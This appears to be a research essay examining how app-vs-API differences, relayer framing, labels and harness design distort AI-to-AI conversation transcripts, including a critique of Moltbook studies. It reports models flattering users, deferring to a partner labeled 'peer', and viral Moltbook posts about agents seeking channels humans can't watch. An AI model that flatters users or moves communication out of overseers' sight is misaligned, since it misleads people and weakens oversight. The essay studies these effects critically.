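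The team ran every question five times by each route between March and May 2026. They used new accounts, turned off memory and opened a fresh chat for every question. They also turned off tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where they could only tell the model not to search. Their software sent the app and API versions of a question within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to happen in between.

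On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. The API was also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app.

| System | Lead in accuracy | Lead in consistency | Lead on the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
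| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | 7.8 |

*Each figure is the API's lead over the app in percentage points. A lead on the sycophancy test means that the API version was less sycophantic.*

The last column, sycophancy, matters most for relays. The test uses posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version that reverses the moral positions, so a model that sides with the poster both times is just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the poster both times in about 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the app. Sycophancy also accounts for a good part of the overall gap, which averages only about 2.4 points on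 the other eight benchmarks.

A model that flatters users will probably flatter its partner in a relay too. Someone who relays messages between two instances of Haiku through the app may therefore see more mutual praise than a researcher who connects them through the API, and both reports could be accurate.

The gap between app and API scores doesn't always go the same way. GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in the app on the social bias test and on one reasoning test. Sonnet beat Haiku by 5.1 points on one reasoning test through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in the app. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, switching from the API to the app made about as much difference as switching from GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.3 within the API.

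Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they added versions of the app's system prompt that people had circulated online. This lowered consistency to roughly the app's level but hardly changed the typical accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel out. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how much the models could reason made a difference in only one of eight tests, and that difference was too small to explain the overall pattern.

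This doesn't prove that the app's hidden layers cause the gap. The companies don't reveal exactly which model version the app uses, so some of the gap could come from comparing two slightly different models. The circulated prompts may also have been incomplete or out of date. The study covers only one subscription level at each company.

Wang and colleagues also tested single benchmark questions, so their study can't show how the two routes compare after 30 turns of conversation. They tested the app with memory and tools off, which made it plainer than the one most relayers use. The gap could be larger in an account with a year of old chats, but nobody has measured that.

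### Twenty turns by hand

Only one study has directly compared long conversations in the app with long conversations through the API, and people relayed half of them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2 played a person with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios. For the app version, research assistants pasted Kimi's messages into ChatGPT and passed the replies back, for 20 turns. For the other version, ChatGPT's replies came from the API. The study tested two ChatGPT models both ways, for a total of 56 conversations. According to OpenAI's documentation, the two API models existed specifically so researchers could evaluate how ChatGPT behaves in the app.

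The models behaved differently through the API than in the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API, such as reinforcing delusions and escalating the drama. In the app, it pointed the user towards help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount.

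Each combination of model and route had just one conversation per scenario, and the two human graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviors. The main results held whichever grader the team relied on. Kimi also responded to what ChatGPT wrote, so a small early difference could send two conversations in different directions. This also happens in ordinary chats, but because of it, the totals make any single reply look more dependent on the route than it is.

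The team also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. Because a model's behavior can change like this, an undated transcript is hard to interpret, whether a person or a program produced it.

### When the facts arrive in pieces

A model can also go wrong in a long conversation even if its context contains every word. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks given either in a single message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then keep relying on it.

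The models' best results were only a little worse, but the difference between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew. A single long conversation is therefore a poorer guide to what a model can do than a single answer would be, and a relay is usually a single long conversation.

Later models have the same problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found that performance dropped 17% when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the largest models kept 94% of their original performance, so splitting up the questions was not the main cause of the drop. Letting the models look up documents improved their answers but did not eliminate the drop.

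Part of the trouble comes from the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated this kind of test on math problems but left the model's past replies out of its context, and performance partly recovered. In one case, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it for several turns until it reached a wrong answer.

If a relayer hits a usage limit and pastes the conversation so far into a new chat, the model receives its own earlier replies as part of a user's message. It may then drop a mistake it had been defending, and readers would probably think the other model had persuaded it.

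These experiments use tasks with correct answers, so they don't prove that a conversation about friendship or consciousness gets worse in the same way. But they offer a more ordinary explanation for some of what happens late in a relay. If two models lose track of who proposed what, or keep returning to an early misunderstanding, they might do the same with a human.

### Neither side has the whole context

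A relayer can remove many of the doubts by publishing both windows, using unpersonalized chats, and writing down the date, the plan and the name of every model involved. The relayer still can't copy the hidden instructions, any reminders or the private reasoning, because the app doesn't show them in full.

A harness records everything the researcher sends, but rerunning a conversation may still mean losing some of the original context. For example, a researcher who wants to test whether a nudge mattered has to delete it. With Claude Fable 5.1, changing an early message invalidates all the private reasoning after it. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, Anthropic rejects such a request unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. If the model then behaves differently, the cause could be the missing nudge or the missing reasoning. The researcher can separate the two by also dropping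 the reasoning from runs that keep the nudge.

The bigger limitation of most harnesses is that they test the API, while most people use the app. Wang and colleagues advise researchers not to generalise from one to the other without evidence, and to report which they used. This limitation doesn't affect claims about a model under stated API settings. But if researchers connect two Claudes through the API and find no flattery, they can't assume that app users would find none.

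A program can also operate the app itself, which combines the realism of a relay with the record-keeping of a harness. Wang and colleagues released the tool they built for this. They limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies, and at that pace 200 conversations of 30 turns would take about five days. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use, whereas nobody objects to a person relaying messages by hand.

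## What the human carrier adds: framing, steering and authorship

Relayers add their own text to the hidden text that companies already give a model. They introduce one model to the other, assign roles and insert a question when the conversation stalls. A published transcript may leave these lines out because the relayer doesn't think of them as part of the conversation, but the models receive them as input like everything else.

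### Coyne's two sets of instructions

Before the heated debate about AIs talking to each other, Coyne had given ChatGPT and Claude the same warning about an apocalyptic future of such conversations. According to *Manufacturing debate*, they agreed on everything and only added more warnings and calls for laws and safety research. Coyne felt that this wasn't really a conversation and assigned them opposite sides, after which they disagreed about everything.

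Both times, the models did what Coyne had set them up to do. Someone who saw only the first transcript might conclude that chatbots talk each other into consensus, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that they are stubborn. Coyne was disappointed that neither model looked for contradictions in the other's case or asked a provocative question, but hadn't told them to and had asked ChatGPT to keep its replies to 50 words. A third run, with opposite sides, room for longer replies and an instruction to attack the other's reasoning, would have been a fairer test of whether they can argue.

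The debate was also less static than Coyne thought. ChatGPT was supposed to be playing an enthusiast, but it gave ground. It began by praising the "seamless integration" that communicating AIs would bring, and by its fifth reply it was writing that a precautionary principle "might indeed be necessary". Claude answered, "Finally, you're starting to understand the severity of this crisis."

ChatGPT may have conceded because Claude's arguments persuaded it, or because the messages seemed to come from an upset user who was shouting and slamming a fist on the table. Chatbots tend to placate upset users, so ChatGPT might have conceded less to a message marked as another chatbot's.

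### The same game with a different opponent

Nobody has rerun Coyne's debate to find out, but several researchers have tested the general point by changing only what they tell a model about its partner.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If you expect the others to guess at random, you expect an average of about 50, so your best guess is 33. If you expect them to guess 33, your best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is the answer if everyone reasons perfectly. Kim gave the game to 28 models, 50 times for each of three descriptions of their fictional opponents: humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you".

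For 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs of either sort. Kim reports a Cohen's d of 2.58 for the gap between humans and other AIs. Cohen's d is a difference divided by how much it varies, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The figure is inflated because Kim calculated it only for models that had already shown a clear gap. Guesses fell by an average of 15.6 points among those 21 models, and by about 12 when the seven that Kim left out are included, which is still a large drop for a change of a few words.

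Kim takes the result as a sign of self-awareness. It's at least as likely that the models were using the label as information about how their opponents would play. People in these experiments typically guess between 22 and 33, so a guess of about 20 makes sense against humans, and a lower one against players who reason further. Adding "like you" lowered the guesses by only about one more point. Kim also describes the AI opponents as "advanced" when reporting the results. The prompts printed in the methods don't contain that word, but if the models saw it, it was another hint to guess low.

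Whatever the explanation, a relayer who adds "This is from another AI", even as a neutral courtesy, can change a model's estimate of how capable its partner is.

It can also affect how generous the model is, though in no consistent direction. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally:

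payoff = (10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

C is the player's own contribution and T is the total. Each point a player gives returns 0.8 points to each player, so the giver loses 0.2 and the pair gains 0.6. Long and Teplica told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or itself, identified by name. The second statement was a lie, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. No version had a human opponent.

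They ran 100 games for each combination of label and instructions. Then they repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking the models for their reasoning or repeating the opponent's name every round.

| Model | Selfish pair, first version | Selfish pair, reworded | Cooperative pair, first version | Cooperative pair, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 | −2.25 | −0.47 |
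| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 | −1.10 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3 | +2.64 | −0.63 | −2.83 | −0.08 |

*Change in the average contribution, out of 10 points, when a model thought it was playing itself. "Selfish" and "cooperative" are the instructions that both players received.*

In the first version, the label made selfish models more generous and cooperative ones less so, by up to 4.2 points in one of the mixed pairings. After the rewording, most of the effect disappeared and some of it reversed, although differences this small may partly be due to chance. Only five or six of the nine pairings of instructions gave statistically significant results. In a third experiment, four copies of Sonnet 4 actually played each other. Cooperative copies gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew this, whereas in the earlier experiments they had given less.

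The reminders may explain some of the difference. Sonnet 4's reasoning included remarks on how often the rules and its opponent's name were repeated, and in one game it mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder". Such remarks were rare, but Long and Teplica suspected that the repetition had made the models wary. Relayers who write "ChatGPT says:" above every message repeat the other model's name in much the same way.

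### Who gives way

Labels also affect which model changes its answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question, read one other copy's answer and then answer again. When two copies had disagreed, they counted how often a copy switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They ran the experiment once with each answer labeled as the copy's own or its peer's, and once without the labels.

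With the labels, Qwen-32B switched answers more often than it kept its own on a test of general knowledge. The gap was 61 percentage points, compared with 2 without the labels. The copies were equally knowledgeable in both versions, so the model was mostly deferring to the word "peer". Other models usually deferred too, but less strongly, and Mistral-7B tended to stick to its own answers on maths problems.

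This experiment used questions with right answers, unlike a debate about friendship or consciousness. Still, the label had more influence than the argument, which readers naturally credit when one model in a relay adopts the other's view.

The stated author of a message can also affect how a model judges it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political and social topics, and varied only the supposed author. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. DeepSeek's model gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It also rated one such statement at 50% with no author and at 0% when told that it had written the statement itself. These are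 extreme cases on a sensitive subject, and most of the shifts were a few points. But a relayer who pastes a message about Chinese politics and adds that it comes from DeepSeek may change how the receiving model judges it.

Leaving the label off is also a framing, because an unlabelled message looks as if the user wrote it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) also reports that models can sometimes identify a partner's model family, especially when it is their own. There is no neutral way to introduce a chatbot, so it makes sense to try more than one. Someone could start with Coyne's transcript and give copies of ChatGPT the debate up to its fifth reply. They could tell half the copies that Claude had written the angry messages and the other half that a member of the public had, then count how many in each half make concessions.

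### Questions between turns

After the debate, Coyne asked ChatGPT whether the two sides had common ground, and ChatGPT said yes. Coyne then remarked that both had "seemed to defend entrenched positions" and asked what ChatGPT thought. "You're right," it replied, and explained what a more critical debate would have looked like. Both questions were leading, and ChatGPT gave the answer each one suggested. They did no harm, because Coyne asked them after the debate had ended and printed them. If Coyne had made the same remark halfway through, ChatGPT might have begun to challenge Claude, and a reader who didn't see the remark would have thought ChatGPT had done so unprompted.

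Relayers are most tempted to step in when nothing is happening, which is when their help is most useful. There is some evidence that such help makes a difference. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 87 stories that people wrote with a language model. The human turns introduced more of the new ideas and shaped the direction of the story, while the model mostly elaborated. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI-only groups began creatively but became less varied with each round, while groups that mixed people and AIs stayed varied.

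If the human carrier has stepped in twice to revive a conversation, the two models will probably look more inventive than they are. When a transcript takes an unexpected turn, it's worth checking who first mentioned the new subject.

### A letter about memory

A relayer can also steer the conversation without adding a comment, because the pasted text itself carries information. Two LessWrong posts by relayers show how easy this is to miss.

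The first, *Field Report*, describes five months of carrying messages between two chatbots. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed Soil, which the relayer started afresh every time, and GPT-4o in ChatGPT, nicknamed Bob2, which had its memory on. The relayer asked Soil to write Bob2 a letter, and reports giving it only one piece of context, that Bob2 "is the system that has been with me for months". In the letter, Soil asked whether accumulated memory changed how Bob2 responded, and whether Bob2 felt "the weight" of being the system the user kept coming back to. The relayer, who hadn't mentioned any weight or burden, felt that one machine had understood another's situation.

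The one sentence of context that the relayer reports giving Soil already describes a long relationship. Soil had evidently read more than that sentence, because its letter mentions that Bob2 had been dealing with "metaphors, GPU temperatures, and fashion critiques", none of which is in the reported context. Soil also wrote that it had itself been "exploring consciousness", so the conversation was already on that sort of subject. The word "burden" is the relayer's, whereas Soil asked about weight, which people often say memories have.

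The remaining claim is only that Claude can understand that one chatbot remembers and another doesn't, and write a thoughtful letter about the difference. This is quite believable. The relayer presented the exchange the right way, by asking readers whether it was only sophisticated role-play and offering to share the logs.

A control could separate the possibilities. Fresh copies of Claude could write 40 letters to each of three recipients: a chatbot with months of memory, a chatbot with none, and a human assistant who has worked for the user for months. If Claude asks the human about the weight of the job as often as it asks the first chatbot about the weight of remembering, the theme comes from the task of writing to someone with long experience. If it also asks the chatbot without memory about the weight of remembering, it is paying little attention to the facts. If the theme appears mainly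 in letters to the chatbot with memory, Claude is probably reasoning about memory, though this wouldn't show whether it feels for the other model.

### An attachment that seemed to spread

The second report makes the bolder claim that one Claude's attachment to a user passed to another Claude. Its author had talked to the first Claude for more than six hours about personal difficulties and felt that it had come to care. The author then opened a new chat and carried messages between the two, giving both the whole conversation. The new Claude soon became protective as well, and described the author's character in terms the author found strikingly accurate. The author concluded that the attachment had passed to the new Claude, since the two had never been in direct contact.

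But the new Claude did have contact with the author through the pasted text. That text presumably held hours of another Claude being warm and worried about the author, and a model that reads such a conversation tends to continue in the same tone. People also reveal much of their character without describing it, so the new Claude could have picked up traits that nobody had spelled out. It also speaks to the author directly in one of the quoted lines.

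The report attributes another line to the new Claude, but that line refers to the new Claude in the third person and reads as though the first Claude wrote it. If so, the speakers got mixed up somewhere between the chat windows and the post, which is easy to do when both are called Claude.

It is easy to test the claim that the new Claude gained knowledge beyond what was in the pasted text. The relayer could write down ten things the first Claude knows, choose five at random, and delete every trace of them from the text before pasting it and asking the new Claude about all ten. If the new Claude does well on the five left in the text, but no better on the deleted five than a Claude that has read nothing, the knowledge came from the text. The relayer would have to switch off the app's memory, since it could supply the deleted five.

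A researcher could test the attachment by giving a fresh Claude an equally tender conversation about a stranger, perhaps an invented one. If Claude becomes just as protective of the stranger, the feeling (or the language of feeling) comes from the text, regardless of whom it is about.

The flattering accuracy of the character sketch should be tested separately, because a kind and slightly vague description fits many people. Ten people could each try to pick out their own sketch from a set of five. By chance, about two would succeed, and six or more would succeed less than 1% of the time. If most did succeed, it would show that a model can infer a person's character from a chat. That would be interesting, but it would not require anything to have been transmitted.

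### Did a model decide to write this?

Relays are weak evidence about initiative, because the models write each message at a person's request. Soil, for example, wrote a letter to Bob2 because the relayer asked for one. To learn what models do on their own, we need to observe them somewhere they can act without being asked, and such a place seemed to open in late January 2026.

Only AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf) are supposed to post on Moltbook. Within days of its launch, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and looking for ways to talk in private. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post that called for spaces where humans couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post.

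Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post on X that 9to5Mac reproduces, Stewart wrote that two of them were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

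This settles the third case and gives strong grounds for suspicion about the other two. It doesn't prove that a person typed those two, since a marketer's agent might have written what its owner wanted to hear. Three screenshots are also too few to establish how much of the forum was fake, and Stewart picked them because they had gone viral, so you would expect more fakes among them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many other posts may reflect what users prompted their bots to say.

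### Reading the gaps between posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human share across the whole forum. Moltbook's agents mostly run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals to look at the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook's own instructions set the interval at four hours or more. A person, by contrast, can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li reasoned that agents left to themselves would post regularly and that human meddling would make the timing erratic. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

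CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose two agents each post six times in 20 hours. The first leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.16. The second posts five times an hour apart, then once more after 16 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6, so its CoV is 1.5. Li would class the first agent as autonomous because its CoV is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its CoV is above 1.

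By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of Moltbook's 55,932 authors had posted too little to classify.

Li also looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes. Accounts with irregular timing started three of them: consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion. An account from the middle group started the anti-human manifestos. For talk of secret languages and agents' fondness for the phrase "my human", the first author's timing was inconclusive. Li traced none of the six themes to a clearly autonomous agent.

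That last finding sounds decisive and is quite weak. Only four of the first authors could be classified. If you picked four accounts at random from a forum where 15.3% are autonomous, the chance of getting no autonomous ones would be:

(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 51%

So the result is about what a coin toss would give, even if autonomous agents were just as likely as anyone else to start a craze. Li also found the first posts by searching for keywords, and the first post to contain a word may not be the one that made the subject popular. For example, the earliest match for "consciousness" was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

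### How far the timing can be trusted

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of a human hand, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. The configuration of one test agent, printed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), tells it not to start a thread unless it has "something truly substantive to say". If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its CoV works out as:

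CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, and one that posts a fifth of the time scores 0.89. An agent would have to post more than three quarters of the time to count as autonomous. One that posts selectively would therefore fall in the middle group even if no human ever intervened.

Choosiness of this kind can't push the score above 1, but a shutdown of Moltbook could. A security breach took the forum offline on January 31, for 44 hours according to Li, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posts exactly every four hours should have a CoV of 0. If its record has ten four-hour gaps before the shutdown, ten after, and one 44-hour gap between them, its CoV is 1.44, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by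 the shutdown.

If Li did leave that gap in, the human share is too high. The shares for shorter periods fit this suspicion. Between February 7 and 10, well after the shutdown, 39.3% of active authors counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Li attributes the difference to accounts that look regular for a few days but turn out to be irregular over longer periods, which may be part of the reason.

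Regular timing doesn't prove that a model is acting freely either, since a spam script on a timer would pass Li's test. The accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours, although Moltbook told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Some owners must have shortened the interval or run something other than the standard software.

Li checked whether other signals supported using timing to measure human influence. Promotional language, phrases typical of a finished assignment and forced talk about being an AI might all suggest a human's influence, but they were no more common among irregular accounts than regular ones (*P* = 0.20, with an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). The account owners' profiles didn't match the timing either. Li concludes that these signals capture different sides of human influence. They might,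 but the results would look the same if the timing had nothing to do with human influence. Li also reports that some clusters of near-identical spam came entirely from irregular accounts, which mildly supports the timing measure.

Li calls the restart the primary validation. When Moltbook came back on February 3, it had reset every agent's login, and Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that agents run by hand returned first. But the reset meant that every owner had to log in again manually, including those whose agents otherwise ran by themselves. The agents that returned early were the ones with attentive owners, and those agents could still have been autonomous. They had probably also posted before the shutdown, so the long gap could have made their timing look irregular.

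Elsewhere, Li says the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6 because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did. The two explanations can't both be right. The test provides little validation because it would have counted as a success whichever group came back first.

Li also treats a theme's decline after the restart as a sign that humans had been keeping it going. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% of the total to 4.0%. But "my human" posts fell more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes those to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The shutdown drove away many of the old accounts and a flood of new ones followed, which would change the conversation whether or not humans were behind it.

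Separate evidence also suggests that people were triggering posts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This supports Li's conclusion, though an agent running on its owner's laptop would also be active mainly during those hours, even if nobody triggered its posts.

Li admits that the study has no accounts whose status is known for certain, and proposes that researchers fix this by running their own agents and prompting only some of them. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that people were probably responsible for a good deal of Moltbook, though nobody knows how much.

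### The instructions behind the agent

Even perfect timing data would not capture most of what owners do. Every Moltbook agent runs on files that set its beliefs, tone and subjects, and its owner can write and edit those files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes such an agent as closer to "a programmable persona" than to an independent actor, but notes that some owners give their agents far more latitude than others.

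Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 people whose agents' posts on Moltbook stood out from the rest. Fifty of them had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. One owner said in an interview that they had given an agent the subject of food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject to finance. This is similar to a human carrier reviving a stalled conversation between models, and it can't be detected from the timing of the posts. The survey covered only owners of distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer, so the typical owner may well interfere less.

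The agents' accounts of themselves echoed their owners. One owner valued angles that were new to him, and his agent said it built its posts around "a non-obvious historical precedent". The researchers had to rely on the owners to relay these accounts. They gave the owners they interviewed four questions to pass on to their agents and asked for the replies unedited. Six of the 11 owners sent replies.

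All this makes it hard to draw conclusions about models from what the agents do. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapt to the agents they interact with, but its analysis assumes that no human users are in the loop. Language models may tend not to adapt to one another, or these agents may have been following their owners' instructions about what to discuss.

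A relayer has every instruction in the two chat windows and can print each one next to the reply it produced. Researchers studying Moltbook had to infer what people had asked their agents to do from timestamps and questionnaires.

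## What the program adds: roles, seeds and forced turns

A harness keeps people from interfering during a conversation, but it repeats the researcher's instructions in every run. An opening line that nudges two chatbots towards philosophy can affect all 200 transcripts in a set and make the results look consistent, whereas a relayer who does the same in one conversation affects only that transcript. Running more conversations reduces the error due to chance, but not an error that every conversation shares.

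A harness therefore moves much of the relayer's influence into code instead of removing it. This is still an improvement, because anyone with the code can run an ablation, which means changing or removing one part of the set-up and running everything again. However, someone has to think of the right part to change.

### Two assistants and no user

aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who let copies of the same model talk for 30 turns, found that GPT-5.2 tends to build things. In one conversation its two copies drew up a "Growth Contract", a plan for professional development, and got as far as version 3.1 before they needed to know whose development it was. Each asked the other for details of its job. One pointed out that it didn't have a job, and the other eventually just picked engineering and carried on.

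This conversation had no user, but each copy received the other's words in its user turns and treated the other as the user who needed help. Some of what looks like GPT-5.2's personality may therefore come from both copies acting as assistants and waiting for a request.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, explain why this is hard to avoid. They had pairs of models solve mazes together, each with half of the map. Many APIs reject a history that begins with the model's own message or contains two of its messages in a row, and some accept only one system prompt. That leaves three ways to present the partner, all slightly odd. The simplest is to label the partner's words as a user's, but models can be too agreeable with users. The program can also paste the whole conversation into one message, like a script, and ask for the next line, which isn't how chat models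 normally work.

Davidson and colleagues chose the third way. In the system prompt, they told each model that the user was an intermediary who would forward its messages to another agent without seeing or changing them, so the program plays the role of a relayer. This may reduce the flattery, but it also tells both models that they are talking to an AI, which could change what they talk about.

aryaj and colleagues tried supplying the missing user by having one copy play the part. Grok 4.1 Fast's "user" complained about a spreadsheet at work, and its partner explained pivot tables. Several turns later, both were writing in capitals about fantasy football, a video game boss and beer. In Claude's version, the two exchanged hearts and goodbyes until the "user" described closing the laptop. The new role produced more everyday subjects, but Grok still escalated and Claude still took ages to leave.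 Those habits evidently don't depend on both models playing assistants, although the "user" was of course a chat model too.

### Free to talk about anything

Each basic run began with one of five open invitations, or seeds, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Each model behaved in roughly the same way whichever seed it got. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept revising them. Grok lapsed into incoherent text on cosmic themes. Claude Opus 4.5 examined its own self-awareness and then had trouble finishing.

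The five seeds are very similar, though. A reader called them "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested telling the models, in a drier seed, that this was a test of what they would write in a loop. aryaj admitted having been slightly worried about this too, and pointed to some runs that began with "talk about climbing".

In the first of these, one copy of GPT-5.2 asked the other what kind of climbing it did. The other replied that it didn't climb but would be glad to help. They then discussed why a route's difficulty grade means different things at different gyms, started polishing a sentence about it, and ended up sending "Grades are local" back and forth.

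aryaj then tried to forbid the pattern with nine rules against frameworks, version numbers, code, checklists and the like. Given an open invitation and these rules, GPT-5.2 began by reflecting on why people can be busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22 it was asking for two words from a menu so that it could assign a ten-minute task. That is fairly strong evidence of a habit, since the model returned to it against explicit instructions.

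With both the rules and the climbing prompt, three runs stayed on climbing and discussed it in great technical detail. One copy traced how a small swing of the body leads to a slipping foot and then a failing hand. aryaj saw the engineering habit here too, but nobody had decided beforehand what would count as its absence, and climbers do talk about technique. A reader's friend who knows climbing thought the copies sounded like people who had read a lot about it but never done it.

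Open-ended seeds can also contain more information than they seem to. *Where does Sonnet 4.5's desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* uses a conversation between Claude and Kimi K2 to illustrate what models do with "no particular instructions". But the person who set up the conversation wrote Kimi's first message, introducing Kimi as "another LLM" and explaining that a human was curious what the two would discuss. Claude immediately asked about Kimi's inner experience.

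Anthropic may have done something similar with Claude Opus 4. In its main example of self-play, the first copy opens by remarking on being connected with another AI model, before its partner has written anything. "You have complete freedom" doesn't mention another model, so the prompt presumably included that information elsewhere. When two models know they are both AIs and can discuss anything, being an AI is an obvious topic. Running the same seeds without telling the models that their partner is an AI would show how much of the interest in consciousness depends on that information.

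A generic start also keeps some behavior from appearing. Lopez, who had catalogued the spiral-obsessed personas on Reddit, tried GPT-4o in aryaj's set-up and got pages about stakeholder engagement. Another reader ran about 30 conversations without seeing a spiral persona. But when Lopez began with an existing persona, the conversation reliably turned mystical. Finding no spiral personas in about 30 conversations puts the rate below about 10% for conversations that start from scratch. The estimate does not extend to accounts with months of history, and the API also differs from the app.

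### No way to leave

Most of these programs require a fixed number of replies. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.5, one copy said they had found "the natural end" and the other agreed. The program kept prompting them, so they sent each other empty messages. Eventually one observed that exchanging silence had become a loop too, and the other replied that even the silence had become "a bit."

The same thing happened when aryaj paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok. They invented a colour called "synchroil", swore an oath to it and wrote a message meant to spread it to other AIs. Then Claude noticed that they were repeating themselves and proposed stopping. Grok agreed, but the program kept giving them turns, so they ended up telling each other that synchroil was at rest.

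Both endings show what the models do when they have to keep replying after they have finished, so it would be misleading to call either one a preference. Anthropic's experiment with an exit remains the best test of this, because copies of Opus 4 that could leave usually did so before the emoji and the silence. Telling a model that it may leave could also influence it, though, by making it think about leaving.

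### What a reader found in the logs

aryaj published the code and the conversations. A reader who opened the file for Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the two copies seemed to know at once that they were both AIs. The reader asked whether these runs had really used the system prompt that aryaj reported, "You are a helpful assistant", because the code also contained another one that someone had disabled. Without being told, the reader added later, Claude models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude.

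The reader also doubted a message in which one copy confessed to having been human all along. The confession followed a stray label that Claude's chat format apparently uses to open the human's turn. Most likely, Claude had stopped replying and begun writing the human's next message, as if completing a document. The other copy then received the confession as its partner's words.

aryaj replied that this was plausible, that the confession had appeared only once, and that there hadn't been many runs. aryaj had also given the conversation back to Claude and asked, "so you were a human all along?" Claude said yes. When aryaj asked it to say directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said it was Claude. The first question was leading, and this is the kind of mistake that a relayer could make just as easily.

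The reply didn't address the system prompt, but it quoted Claude's answer to the leading question, in which Claude said that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't mention a conversation between AIs. Claude's remark supports the reader's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because Claude could have inferred the setup from the conversation. If the reader is right, Claude had different instructions from GPT-5.2 and Grok, and some of its interest in its own nature may have come from those instructions.

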